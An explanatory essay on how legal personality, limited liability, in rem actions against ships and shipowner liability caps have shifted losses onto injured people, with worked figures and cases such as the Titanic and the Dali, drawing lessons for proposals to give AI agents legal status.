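# How new forms of legal personality have been used to escape liability, and what this teaches about legal status for AI agents

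## What legal personality does and how it can be used to escape liability

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The law grants it, and anything that has it is a "legal person". Human beings are legal persons from birth, and companies, universities and states are legal persons too. Legislatures and courts have also given personality, or something that works much like it, to ships, temple deities and rivers.

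Creating a new legal person changes who is liable when something goes wrong. If a company's chemical plant poisons a well, the neighbours can claim against the company, but usually not against the people behind it, however rich they are. Other forms of legal personality have helped injured people by giving them a ship to seize or a fund to claim on when the owner was out of reach. Anyone who wants to give legal status to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make transactions with little supervision, faces the same choice between shielding owners and helping the injured. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) described personality for AI as mostly theoretical, but in June 2026 a draft bill in Delaware proposed a company with an AI agent as its manager.

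### A bundle of capacities

The legal theorist Kurki treats legal personality as a bundle of separate "incidents" that the law can grant in different combinations. Some require no ability to act. A baby can own property and, through a representative, enter contracts and win damages in lawsuits. Other incidents presuppose an agent, such as an adult's power to sign contracts herself and her duty to pay for the harm she does. The law has often mixed the two groups in odd ways. Before the Civil War, slaves in the United States were property and could not make enforceable contracts, yet courts could convict them of crimes. American corporations hold some constitutional rights, while European ones mostly stand outside fundamental-rights law.

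The older and still dominant theory divides the world into persons, who can hold rights or duties, and things, which cannot. Kurki grants that this theory is easier to explain and draws a clearer line. But treating legal personality as a bundle of capacities is more useful for questions of liability, because a legislature that creates a new legal status has to decide on each capacity, and some combinations are dangerous. An entity might have the power to own and trade but no duty to pay for injuries, or it might have that duty but no assets to pay with. Legal personality is also separate from moral status, which concerns whether a being matters for its own sake. A holding company has legal personality, but nobody thinks it has moral status.

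Kurki also distinguishes a person from the legal identity they act under, which he calls a "legal platform". Jane Smith has one such identity from birth to death. If she sets up Jane Smith, Inc., she has two, and she can sell the second. A corporate group can create dozens of subsidiaries and move assets and liabilities among them at will. Nearly everything that follows depends on how easily an owner can create, empty and discard such an identity.

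### Separate pools of property

An entity that can own property has a pool of assets separate from its owners' assets. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) call this separation asset partitioning and regard it as the one indispensable function of organisational law. The company's creditors have first claim on its property, ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors. In an ordinary business corporation, the company's creditors also cannot claim the owners' houses and savings. This rule is called limited liability, and it means that owners lose at most what they put into the entity.

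The ordinary reasons for both are good. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm that runs a chain of hotels and also owns oil fields. A company that supplies linen to the hotels can judge whether they are sound, since it probably supplies other hotels too, but it knows nothing about oil. If each line of business sits in its own company, the hotels can still pay the supplier when the oil business collapses, so the supplier can offer better terms. The gain is larger in a firm with thousands of shareholders. If the firm's assets were not kept separate from theirs, a lender would have to look into the finances of every shareholder and of every other business they had invested in.

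Limited liability has its own benefits. An investor can spread savings over many companies without risking everything on the worst of them or checking whether fellow shareholders can pay their part. Limited liability also makes shares easy to trade, because a share is worth much the same to any buyer. LoPucki (2026) argues in *Against Limited Liability* that owners who control a business should lose their protection against injury claims, but concedes that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's points about diversification and monitoring other investors' wealth were persuasive when they made them in 1985.

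These arguments for limited liability were arguments against one alternative, in which each shareholder could owe the whole of the company's debt. California had a milder rule until 1931, under which a holder of five percent of the shares was liable for five percent of whatever the company could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman think that a rule like this, applied to injury claims, would keep shares tradable. They also point out that businesses can limit liability to lenders without a statute by writing the limit into the loan. England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. The law gave none of those shareholders limited liability, so the companies tried to get it by contract. A company cannot make such a contract with strangers it might injure, so only the law protects shareholders from their claims. Hansmann and Kraakman call this protection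 a historical accident, left over from a time when few injuries could bankrupt a company.

Evasion here means using a separate legal person so that those who control and profit from an activity avoid liability the law would otherwise place on them. It need not involve breaking a rule. A shareholder who loses only the price of the shares when a properly funded company fails has not evaded liability. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* argues that shareholders act opportunistically when their company does things likely to hurt people without a reasonable amount of liability insurance or cash reserves. A reasonable amount is easier to judge for a taxi firm, with its long record of accidents, than for a firm using a new technology with no such record. American law mostly does not apply this test. According to LoPucki, no general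 rule requires a business entity to hold any minimum of capital or insurance, and underfunding alone is not enough to make a court pierce the veil, which means ordering the owners to pay the company's debts.

### Why accident victims lose most

Banks that lend to small companies know about limited liability and often ask for a way around it. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 59% of the firms with debt had secured it with a personal guarantee, a promise by the owner to pay if the firm does not, and 51% had pledged business assets. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and reached more than 6,500 small employers (Martin, 2026, *Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey*). Parent companies also commonly waive limited liability towards a subsidiary's lenders when that makes the loan cheaper.

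Lawyers call the neighbour with the poisoned well an involuntary creditor, meaning someone who has a claim because of an injury, never chose to deal with the entity and could not bargain for protection. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman based their case against limited liability on the difference between such people and lenders. A lender can check the company's assets and charge more for a risky loan or refuse it, but an accident victim has neither option, so the owner alone decides how much property to expose to the victim's claim.

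Bankruptcy makes injured people's position worse. American law ranks their claims below those of secured creditors, who hold rights over particular assets, and equal to ordinary unpaid bills. A bank with a mortgage on the plant and a guarantee from the owner can therefore take the plant ahead of the injured neighbours and then pursue the owner for the rest, which the neighbours cannot do. Customers and employees are harder to classify, because they chose to deal with the company but may not have known the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman would treat a claim as involuntary if the person could not have judged the risk beforehand and declined to deal.

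### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

An entity is judgment-proof when it holds too little to pay the damages a court would award. Its victims then go without full compensation. The entity also has less reason to be careful before any accident happens, an effect Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 in either case.

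Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $0.5 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. For an owner who must pay for all the harm, the precaution lowers the expected yearly loss from $1 million to $0.2 million. The owner takes the precaution because it saves $0.8 million a year and costs $0.5 million.

If the plant instead belongs to an entity that holds $5 million, the entity can lose at most $5 million. Its expected yearly loss is then $0.05 million without the precaution and $0.01 million with it. The precaution would cost $0.5 million and save the entity only $0.04 million, so the entity does not take it. Its managers may be competent and well informed, and their calculation is correct given the entity's limited liability.

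In general the precaution pays when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the precaution, *H* is the harm, *A* is what the entity holds and *c* is the cost of the precaution. With the figures above, the entity needs at least $62.5 million at stake before care is worth its while. It does not need the whole $100 million, which matters to anyone setting a minimum. Shavell shows that when injurers can choose any level of care, those with very few assets take none at all, and care then rises as their assets rise.

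The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, an injurer that has taken proper care pays nothing, so the precaution eliminates its expected liability instead of only reducing it. The threshold in the example drops to $50 million, since 1% of that equals the cost of the precaution. Shavell concludes that the problem is less pronounced under negligence, but in this example an entity with $5 million still has no financial reason to take the precaution.

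Thin funding also allows activities to continue that ought to stop. Suppose the plant earns $0.3 million a year before accident costs. An owner with full liability would face at least $0.7 million a year in precautions and remaining risk, and would shut it down. The entity with $5 million skips the precaution, expects to lose $0.05 million a year to accidents, and keeps running at a profit, while its neighbours bear an expected loss of $0.95 million a year. The entity also won't insure voluntarily, because a fairly priced policy for the full harm would cost $1 million a year, and 95 cents of each dollar would pay for losses the entity would never bear.

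The model leaves out some restraints on real firms, including criminal penalties and safety inspections, both of which Shavell discusses as remedies. A business with a valuable name or licence can also lose more than its money. But an entity set up to hold one dangerous activity may have no valuable name to lose.

### Five routes

An owner who wants to leave harms with other people has five main ways of doing it.

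- The owner can underfund the entity, by putting in little money, buying little insurance and drawing profits out as dividends.
- The owner can split one business among many entities, so that each answers only for its own part.
- The owner can hide who controls the entity, behind nominees or a chain of other companies, so that a claimant never finds the person worth suing.
- The owner can move the entity to a lenient jurisdiction, where the law asks for little money and the courts may decline to enforce foreign judgments.
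- The owner can close the entity and distribute its assets before the claims arrive.

A company can be underfunded without looking poor. Hansmann and Kraakman describe a shareholder who lends the company money instead of contributing it as capital. The company's plant is just as large, but every dollar of debt reduces what is left for the people it injures, and a secured loan is repaid before their claims. LoPucki describes dividends as a one-way valve through which money leaves the company. In the example above, the accident happens on average once in a hundred years, and in all the other years the profits go to the parent.

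A company with $100 million and twenty such plants would fit the precaution at every one. If it split into twenty companies with $5 million each, none of them would, although the group would be exactly as rich as before. But the hotel and oil business also split itself, for its creditors' convenience, so the structure alone doesn't show why a firm split. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that a firm dividing itself to escape injury claims will probably create more subsidiaries than lenders have any use for, and will put its riskiest work in separate companies.

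Verstein, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that American states, which compete for incorporation fees, profit from expanding limited liability while victims bear the losses. Hansmann and Kraakman remark that if the state of incorporation could set the limit for every accident, Delaware would have a strong incentive to cap any company's liability at, say, $5,000. They would let the law of the place where the accident happened set the limit.

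By dissolving early, a company can escape liability for harm that takes a long time to appear. When they wrote, Delaware allowed claims for three years after a company dissolved, and the model statute for other states allowed five. If a company dissolved soon after exposing people to a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later, both periods would end before the victims fell ill.

### What famous cases leave out

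Much of the evidence about these routes comes from lawsuits and scandals. Judges and reporters examine the structures in detail, so these cases are good evidence of how evasion works, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Nobody has a reason to write about a corporate group that set up forty subsidiaries to satisfy its lenders, insured them properly and paid its claims. Defenders of limited liability therefore ask where all the uncompensated victims are.

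The most successful evasions may also leave the least trace in the record, because few lawyers will spend years suing a company with no money, and an owner who hides well never appears in a judgment. Counting firms across whole industries avoids part of this problem. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and attributed this to firms wanting to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of those firms were subsidiaries of larger ones.

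## Whether the thing itself should answer: ships as defendants

Each of the five routes leaves an injured person with a claim and too little property to satisfy it. Under maritime law, by contrast, if a ship sinks another vessel, the victims can sue the ship itself, and if nobody pays them, the court sells it and gives them the money. Lawyers call this an action in rem (against a thing), as opposed to an action in personam (against a person).

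Judges have often gone further and described the ship as a person. Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, quotes a 1902 American opinion in which a ship acquires "a personality of her own" when she is launched. In practice, this personality mostly helped the people a ship harmed, although the description makes the ship sound like an early form of the company that shields its owners from such people.

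### Arresting a ship

A collision gives the victim a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that exists from the moment of the accident, before any lawsuit. Some debts, such as unpaid crew wages and salvage rewards, also create one. The list varies by country. For example, a fuel supplier can have a maritime lien in the United States but not in England. The leading English case, *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), described the lien as travelling with the ship into anyone's possession. Someone who buys the ship at full price without knowing about the collision therefore buys it subject to the victim's claim.

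To enforce the lien, the victim starts an action in rem in a port where the ship has called. An officer of the court arrests the ship, and nobody may then move it. The owner can usually get it back by giving the court bail or other security. If no one comes forward, the victim wins judgment against the ship and the court sells it. All other claims on the ship become claims on the sale money, and the buyer gets the ship free of them.

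When a court sells a ship to pay claims against it, collision victims are usually paid before the bank that holds the mortgage. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of shipping cases, Australian courts follow English practice and first pay the costs of arresting and selling the ship, then maritime liens, which include collision victims' claims, then mortgages, though they can change the order when justice demands it. Suppose the ship sells for $10 million, the costs are $0.5 million, the victims are owed $6 million and the bank is owed $8 million. The victims receive the full $6 million and the bank receives $3.5 million. If the bank instead had a mortgage on a factory that injured its neighbours, and the sale price and costs were the same, it would take its $8 million first and leave them $1.5 million. A bank that lends against ships therefore has its own reason to check that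 the owner insures them and hires a competent crew.

The ship's value also limits what the victim can get if the owner stays away. Since *The Dictator* (1892), English courts have treated an owner who appears in court to defend the ship as a party to the case, and if that owner was answerable for the accident, the judgment can reach the owner's other property. If the claim is $30 million and the ship is worth $10 million, an owner who appears may owe $30 million, while one who stays away loses the ship. An owner whose other property is beyond the court's reach may prefer to give up the ship.

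In England, owners of damaged cargo have no maritime lien, only a statutory right to sue the ship, but a shipowner cannot defeat that right by selling the ship after they sue. In *Monica S*, as summarised in the CML CMI Database, cargo owners began such a suit on 11 November 1966. By early January, before they had served the papers, the shipowner had transferred the *Monica Smith* to another company and the ship had been renamed *Monica S*. The judge held that the right had attached to the ship when the claimants started the suit. On Corcione's reading, he foresaw that owners would otherwise hurry to sell their ships as soon as someone sued.

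### The ship as offender

In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall treated a ship as an offender in *The Little Charles*, a case under the American embargo laws. Two later Supreme Court cases applied the same idea to piracy. An 1819 Act of Congress allowed courts to condemn any vessel from which someone had committed a "piratical aggression". In August 1822 an American warship captured the *Palmyra*, a private brig with a Spanish royal commission to attack enemy shipping. Her crew had plundered two merchant ships. The brig's owners argued that a court could not condemn her until the crew had been convicted.

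Justice Joseph Story rejected the argument in the US Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827). He wrote that a felon's goods passed to the English crown only after a conviction, but that in a seizure under a statute of this kind the offence attached to the thing, and the case against the thing did not depend on any case against a person. The decision is famous for this reasoning, but the owners got their brig back because the judges divided over whether the facts justified condemning it, which left the lower court's acquittal in place. They lost only the $10,288.58 in damages that the lower court had awarded them for the capture.

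The owners of the *Malek Adhel* lost their ship because of what her captain did, although the government admitted that they had neither planned nor authorised it. She left New York on 30 June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, with a cannon on board and Joseph Nunez as captain. Over the following weeks Nunez stopped and fired on passing ships, sometimes on the pretext of needing to set his chronometer. He made a Portuguese captain pay twenty dollars for the shot Nunez had fired at him.

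In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship even though its owners were innocent. The judges reasoned that treating the ship as the offender was the only adequate way to suppress wrongs committed with ships or to compensate victims. The opinion quoted Marshall, who had conceded in *The Little Charles* that inanimate matter can commit no offence but thought that a ship's crew animated it, so that the ship "acts and speaks by the master". The judges returned the owners' cargo because the statute mentioned only vessels and they saw no public policy that required taking more. The owners' innocence saved the cargo but not the ship, which suggests that the judges relied more on policy than on any belief about guilty objects.

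*The China* raised a harder question of fault. New York required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and the first pilot to offer was entitled to the job. On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China*, leaving New York under such a pilot, ran into the brig *Kentucky* near Sandy Hook and sank her. The collision was entirely the pilot's fault. The shipowners said it was unjust to make them pay for the fault of a man whom the law had forced on them, and English courts would have agreed.

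The US Supreme Court's *The China* (1868) held the ship liable. Justice Noah Swayne's main reason was that a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because he could not pay a large judgment. The victims of the worst accidents would then be the most likely to go uncompensated. Shavell modelled this judgment-proof problem more than a century later. Swayne added that the pilot worked for the ship's benefit and the owners paid him, and that they had voluntarily sent the ship to New York, knowing its rules.

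The ship's liability could also exceed the owner's. In *Homer Ramsdell v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the Supreme Court held that an owner was not personally liable at common law for the negligence of a compulsory pilot, so a victim could recover from the shipping company only by suing the ship. *The Barnstable*, decided the same year, held a ship liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of her, including a charterer. Because possession had to be lawful, the owner's risk depended on whom they chose to trust with the ship, and the ship would not be liable for a collision caused by a thief.

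### The quarrel over the fiction

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, called a ship "the most living of inanimate things" in *The Common Law* (1881). He saw a practical argument for holding the ship itself liable, since it is easier to seize a foreigner's ship at home than to send the victims to seek a remedy in foreign courts. But he suspected that the rule had really grown out of the older practice of forfeiting objects that had killed someone. The lawyer Benedict, quoted in *United States v. Ten Cases*, also gave the practical argument for forfeitures, writing that ships and goods are in many cases the only things a court can reach.

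English judges had another reason to speak of the ship as a defendant. *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam* (Cremean, 2024) retells Lord Steyn's account of a long conflict in which the common law courts blocked the Admiralty Court from hearing cases against people, but not cases against ships. Admiralty judges and lawyers kept their cases by insisting that the defendant was the ship. On this account, the fiction protected the Admiralty Court's business, and victims benefited because that court had a remedy the others lacked.

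Once Parliament had merged the courts in the 1870s, the fiction lost this purpose, and English judges increasingly described the action in rem as a way to make the owner come to court. The House of Lords completed the change in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in 1997 and reported in 1998. In 1987 a fire broke out on a ship carrying 850 tonnes of munitions from Sweden to India. The Indian government sued the shipping company in India over 51 discarded shells worth about £9,000, and later began an action in rem in England over heat damage to the whole cargo. A British statute barred a second suit between the same parties on the same cause of action after a foreign judgment. The Indian government argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England.

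The House of Lords held that the owners are parties to an action in rem from the moment the claimant serves the papers, so the statute barred the second suit. Lord Steyn compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which builders can remove once the building is up. The shipowner won because the judges discarded the fiction that the ship itself is the defendant, which would have let a claimant who had sued for too little sue again.

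Critics attacked the reasoning at once. Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, objected that it could not explain why a maritime lien survives a sale. If the action is against the owner, it is hard to see why a buyer who had no part in the collision should lose the ship. Lord Steyn had expressly set maritime liens aside as a separate and complex subject, so the decision does not address the strongest argument for the ship's separate liability. West, in *Arbitrations, Admiralty actions in rem and the arrest of ships*, opens with the opposite complaint, that a fiction is a poor reason to take one man's property to pay for another man's wrong, but adds that the artificiality is what helps maritime claimants.

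Australian judges have partly taken the opposite view. In a 2006 case Justice Allsop said that the action is against the ship when it begins, and that treating it as a claim against a person would make the action "a dangerous lottery" for creditors. Yet Australian law still bars claimants from suing a ship unless its owner is personally liable. Cremean traces this rule to an unnecessarily broad remark in an English judgment of 1893 and wants it abolished. He also shows that even English judges never applied it completely, because they let a lien bind later owners who owed nothing themselves.

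The two theories give the same result in an ordinary collision, where the owner's own crew is at fault and the owner still has the ship. If a charterer or compulsory pilot was in control of the ship, the victim can recover more under the American theory. Under both theories, the buyer of a ship is exposed to any existing lien on it.

### When the state sues the thing

Governments use the same fiction for their own benefit. In civil forfeiture the state brings a case against property used in an offence, and the owner appears only as a claimant asking for it back. *The Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel* were both forfeiture cases. Under the 1819 Act the money from a condemned ship went to the government and the captors, with no share reserved for the crews Nunez had fired on. In the *Malek Adhel* the Court itself noted that the general rule for ordinary wrongs at sea was full compensation, not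 forfeiture. This matters to owners because forfeiture takes the whole ship however small the offence, while a victim can recover no more than the loss.

The doctrine later reached cars. Tina Bennis and her husband jointly owned a car, which Michigan took after police caught him in it with a prostitute. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution did not entitle her to keep her share by proving that she had known nothing of his conduct. The majority relied on *The Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel*. The practical argument from those cases hardly applied, since Michigan knew who both owners were and could easily reach them.

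Police in Alabama seized two women's cars while other people were using them, and each woman waited more than a year to get hers back. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the women argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on whether the police could hold the cars until the forfeiture case was decided. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the state must provide a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. A shipowner can usually free an arrested ship within days by posting security, so car owners may have less practical protection than shipowners.

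### Who gained from the ship's personality

These cases give little support to the idea that shipowners used the ship's personality to escape liability. Owners kept arguing against the doctrine, which owners with good lawyers would not have done if it protected them. In *The China*, the owners argued that the ship should not be liable if they were not. In *The Indian Grace*, the shipping company asked the court to look past the ship to its owner, while the claimant defended the fiction that the ship was a separate defendant. The owners of the *Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel* also wanted the court to consider what people had done.

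American law lets a victim sue both the ship and its owner. In the Ninth Circuit case *Italian Motorship Ilice* (1976), California sued over a collision and named the ship, its owner, the compulsory pilot and the master as separate defendants, so the ship's liability added a source of payment without removing any.

Reported cases are biased toward ships that survived and came within a court's reach. If the *China* had sunk along with the *Kentucky*, there would have been nothing to arrest. Medieval maritime law, as Swayne described it, made this worse by discharging the owner entirely if the ship was lost or if the owner abandoned it to the creditors, who in return had first claim on it. That rule let owners escape liability, and so did an 1851 Act of Congress which, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Norwich Company v. Wright*, capped a blameless owner's collision liability at the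 value of the ship and the freight it was earning. Owners could also put each ship in a separate company. All of these devices limit what a claimant can take from the owner, and none of them depends on treating the ship as a person.

### Choosing a thing that can answer

A legislature can copy the action in rem to give victims something to claim against, but only if the thing resembles a ship in three ways. It must be valuable, because the victim can collect no more than the sale price if the owner doesn't appear in court. A court must be able to seize it, as courts can seize ships because they have to enter ports to earn money. It must be hard to swap for another. The *Monica Smith* was still the same ship after its name and owner changed, whereas a company can sell its plant and leave its unsecured creditors with a claim on whatever remains of the price.

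The rule that accident victims are paid before lenders is as important as the right to sue the ship itself. If lenders were paid first, an owner could mortgage the ship to its full value, and victims could arrest it and still recover nothing. If the statute also lets the state use the same procedure to punish, innocent owners need a defence written into it, because after *Bennis* they cannot count on the Constitution for one.

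Software is poorly suited, on nearly every count, to being sued as ships are, which is a problem for proposals to treat AI agents this way. An operator can copy a program and run it in another country within minutes, and the copy that a court seizes may be worth nothing at auction. A law that made AI agents liable in this way would have to attach the liability to something the operator cannot easily replace, such as a deposit or the computers on which the agent runs.

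## Capping liability, splitting fleets and choosing a flag: how shipowners reduced what they could lose

Maritime law lets victims sue a ship, but it also lets its owner ask a court to cap what they can collect. Owners also put each ship in a separate company and register ships in countries whose rules are easy to satisfy. Unlike the ship's legal personality, these devices have helped owners leave losses with other people.

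### The American cap

Under the US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, a shipowner owes at most the value of the ship plus its "pending freight", the money it was earning on the voyage. Courts value the ship as it is after the accident, so a sunken ship adds almost nothing to the cap. Congress passed the Act to encourage shipbuilding and investment, and British owners had had a cap since the 1730s. The cap covers collisions and lost cargo but not crew wages, according to FindLaw's *General limit of liability*.

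The owner loses this protection if the accident happened with the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that the owner shared in the fault or knew about it. Because a company can know things only through its people, American courts ask what its officers, managers and supervising staff knew, including those on shore, according to *Without Limits?*, a February 2026 analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A crew's mistake at sea usually leaves the cap in place. For example, the fishing vessel *Gulf Shore* hit an oil platform while a broken refrigeration system was distracting its crew. The trial court found that the ship's owner, Omega Protein, could have done more to teach crews how to avoid collisions, but it blamed the accident on a mistake of navigation and found that the company had no part in it. The appeals court agreed, according to a briefing on the Act by the USITC,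 a US government trade agency.

To use the cap, the owner petitions a federal court and puts up the ship's value, called the limitation fund, in money or a guarantee. The judge then orders everyone with a claim to bring it in that one case. *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, a guide from the shipowners' mutual insurer UK P&I Club, lists this order among the main advantages for owners. The court decides whether negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident and, if so, whether the owner was privy to that cause. An owner who wins on either point loses no more than the fund.

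The cap can also protect a shipowning company's shareholders. Courts have treated corporate shareholders as "owners" under the Act, according to Brais Law, a maritime law firm. Even if a victim persuades a court to pierce the corporate veil, the shareholders may be able to limit their liability too.

### A $50 million ship and a $5 million wreck

Suppose a ship worth $50 million hits a pier and burns, leaving a wreck worth $5 million. The ship was earning $1 million on the voyage, so the limitation fund is $6 million. The claims come to $200 million, and the claimants share the fund in proportion to their losses, so each gets three cents on the dollar.

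If hull insurance covered the ship's full value, the insurer pays the owner $45 million, and under the US Supreme Court's decision in *The City of Norwich* (1886) the owner does not have to add that money to the fund. The owner loses $6 million and everyone else loses $194 million. The owner also pays less under this rule when the ship is more badly damaged. If the damage had been only $10 million, the fund would have been $41 million.

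Congress softened the rule for deaths and injuries after the liner *Morro Castle* burned in 1934, killing about 123 people. Its owners had tried to limit their liability to $20,000, according to The Transportation Lawyer (2023). Owners of seagoing ships must now raise the share of the fund for death and injury claims to at least $420 per ton, and only those claimants can draw on the added money. Suppose the ship in the example measures 30,000 tons and $40 million of the $200 million in claims is for deaths and injuries. Those claimants' share of the ordinary fund is only $1.2 million, so the owner must raise it to $12.6 million. They then get about 32 cents on the dollar, while the pier's owner still gets three cents.

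Many other maritime countries follow a 1976 convention that ties the cap to the ship's size, so the cap is the same whether or not the ship is wrecked. Under its 1996 Protocol, the limits in force since 2015 cap liability for a 30,000-ton ship at about 18.4 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for property claims and twice that for deaths and injuries. At $1.35 each, those caps are roughly $25 million and $50 million.

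| Rule | Owner pays | Property claimants get, per dollar | Injured people and families get, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $200 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| US cap without the top-up | $6 million | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| US cap with the top-up | $17.4 million | $0.03 | $0.32 |
| 1996 Protocol | $64.9 million | $0.16 | $1.00 |

In return for the larger sums, shipowners got a cap that is hard to break. The convention's cap stops applying only if the owner personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. Careless management can defeat the American cap, but it is not enough to defeat the convention's.

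### The *Titanic* in New York

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. A British company owned the ship, and an American shipping trust organised by J. P. Morgan owned that company through a chain of other companies. British law already capped an owner's liability by the ship's tonnage, which for the *Titanic* would have meant roughly $3 million. The company instead asked a federal court in New York to apply the American cap, which was the value of what remained of the ship plus the pending freight. Little remained except some lifeboats, so the fund came to about $92,000, against claims of about $16 million.

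In *Oceanic Steam Navigation Company v. Mellor* (1914), the US Supreme Court held, against the claimants, that the American cap on shipowners' liability could apply to a British ship that sank on the high seas. Holmes, by then a justice, reasoned that Congress could limit what American courts would award, even when foreign law had created the claim. People who sued in New York hoping for American damages therefore faced the American cap too.

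The company still had to show that it had no privity or knowledge, and its managing director had been on board. The parties settled before the court decided whether it had. The settlement of about $664,000 was seven times the fund but only about 4% of what was claimed.

### The *Dali* and the Baltimore bridge

The container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, both Singapore companies, filed a *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) that proposed capping their liability at $43.67 million. They valued the ship at no more than $90 million before the accident, which was also its insured value. They then subtracted $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, and added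 $1.17 million of freight (36 days' hire at $32,500 a day).

Maryland officials have estimated that a new bridge will cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, the ABA Journal reported. Even with no other claims, the fund would have covered about one percent of that.

The companies ended up paying far more. In October 2024 they agreed to pay the federal government $101.98 million, nearly all of the $103.08 million it had claimed for its response to the collapse, according to *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit* (U.S. Justice Department). In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2026). The two settlements total more than fifty times the cap the companies had asked for. They also settled with the families of the dead workers for undisclosed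 sums.

The most likely reason is that they might have lost the cap at trial. The judge had planned to hear evidence about maintenance and crew training as well as the ship's electrical system. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to one loose signal wire and concluded that the disaster was preventable, but they also blamed the shipbuilder. In May 2026 prosecutors charged two Synergy companies and the ship's technical superintendent with offences including conspiracy and failing to tell the Coast Guard at once about a hazardous condition. If the prosecutors can prove that staff on shore knew of the danger, the company will struggle to show that it did not. Maryland's attorney general said that insurance was one limit on the settlement, and that the state had examined the companies' resources and concluded that it had recovered as much as it could from them.

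A tonnage cap might have served Maryland worse than the American cap did. Under the 1996 Protocol's formula, liability for a ship of the *Dali*'s 95,128 tons would be capped at about $60 million for property and $119 million for deaths and injuries. Maryland would have had to share the $60 million with other property claimants unless it could prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing. The American fund was smaller, but the shipowner risked losing the cap, which gave the state something to bargain with.

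The Act protects owners and anyone who runs the ship as if they owned it, and managers usually fall outside it. The claimants asked the judge to rule before trial that Synergy, the manager, could not use the cap. He refused because the facts were in dispute. According to Squire Patton Boggs, he considered who hired the crew, arranged the insurance and took responsibility for repairs. A manager that admits to having had more control has a better claim to the cap, but it also finds it harder to blame someone else for the ship's condition.

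No court has decided whether either company may limit its liability. The trial was due to open on 1 June 2026, but Judge James Bredar postponed it indefinitely after a rush of settlements (Kunzelman, 2026, *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*). All but 10 of the 54 original claims had ended by late August, so a court may never rule on the question (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*).

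### A different rule about economic loss

On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims, on grounds unrelated to the cap. He applied *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Company v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision. A dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. They could not recover their lost profits because they did not own the propeller. American maritime law still generally bars claims for purely economic loss by people whose own property was not damaged.

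The rule barred claims by longshoremen who lost work when the port closed, a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth, and a sugar refiner. Baltimore city may continue with a claim for a water main under the river, and the county may continue with one for its waterways and shoreline. Four claims for damaged cargo also survive (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

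A cap reduces what people with valid claims receive, while *Robins* leaves some people who lost money with no claim at all. The longshoremen would have got nothing even from a rich shipowner with uncapped liability. Their losses are therefore little evidence of evasion, and a legislature that wanted to compensate them would have to change negligence law rather than the law on shipowning companies.

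### The *Atlantic Asphalt*

The next test of the American cap may come from New Orleans. On 13 November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* lost her steering on the Mississippi and struck the *American Heritage*, a moored river cruise ship, which capsized within about ten minutes. All 191 people on board survived and 32 people were injured, according to The Maritime Executive's *Four American Heritage Crewmembers Sue Operator of Asphalt Tanker* (2026). The port obtained a warrant to arrest the tanker and sued her owner and manager for at least $1 million. NPR's *New Orleans port sues owners of tanker involved in Mississippi crash* (2026) identifies the owner as Nave Shipping SA and the manager as Thome Ship Management.

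Within eleven days claimants had filed 13 lawsuits, and the tanker's owners were seeking to limit their liability. Their lawyers told the court that the ship had been in good order and that its steering had failed "sudden and without warning". This is the natural argument for an owner who must prove it did not know of the problem. *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports two breakdowns in 2024 and a complete loss of electrical power in December 2025, which claimants can cite in response. It is not yet known whether those faults were related to the steering failure.

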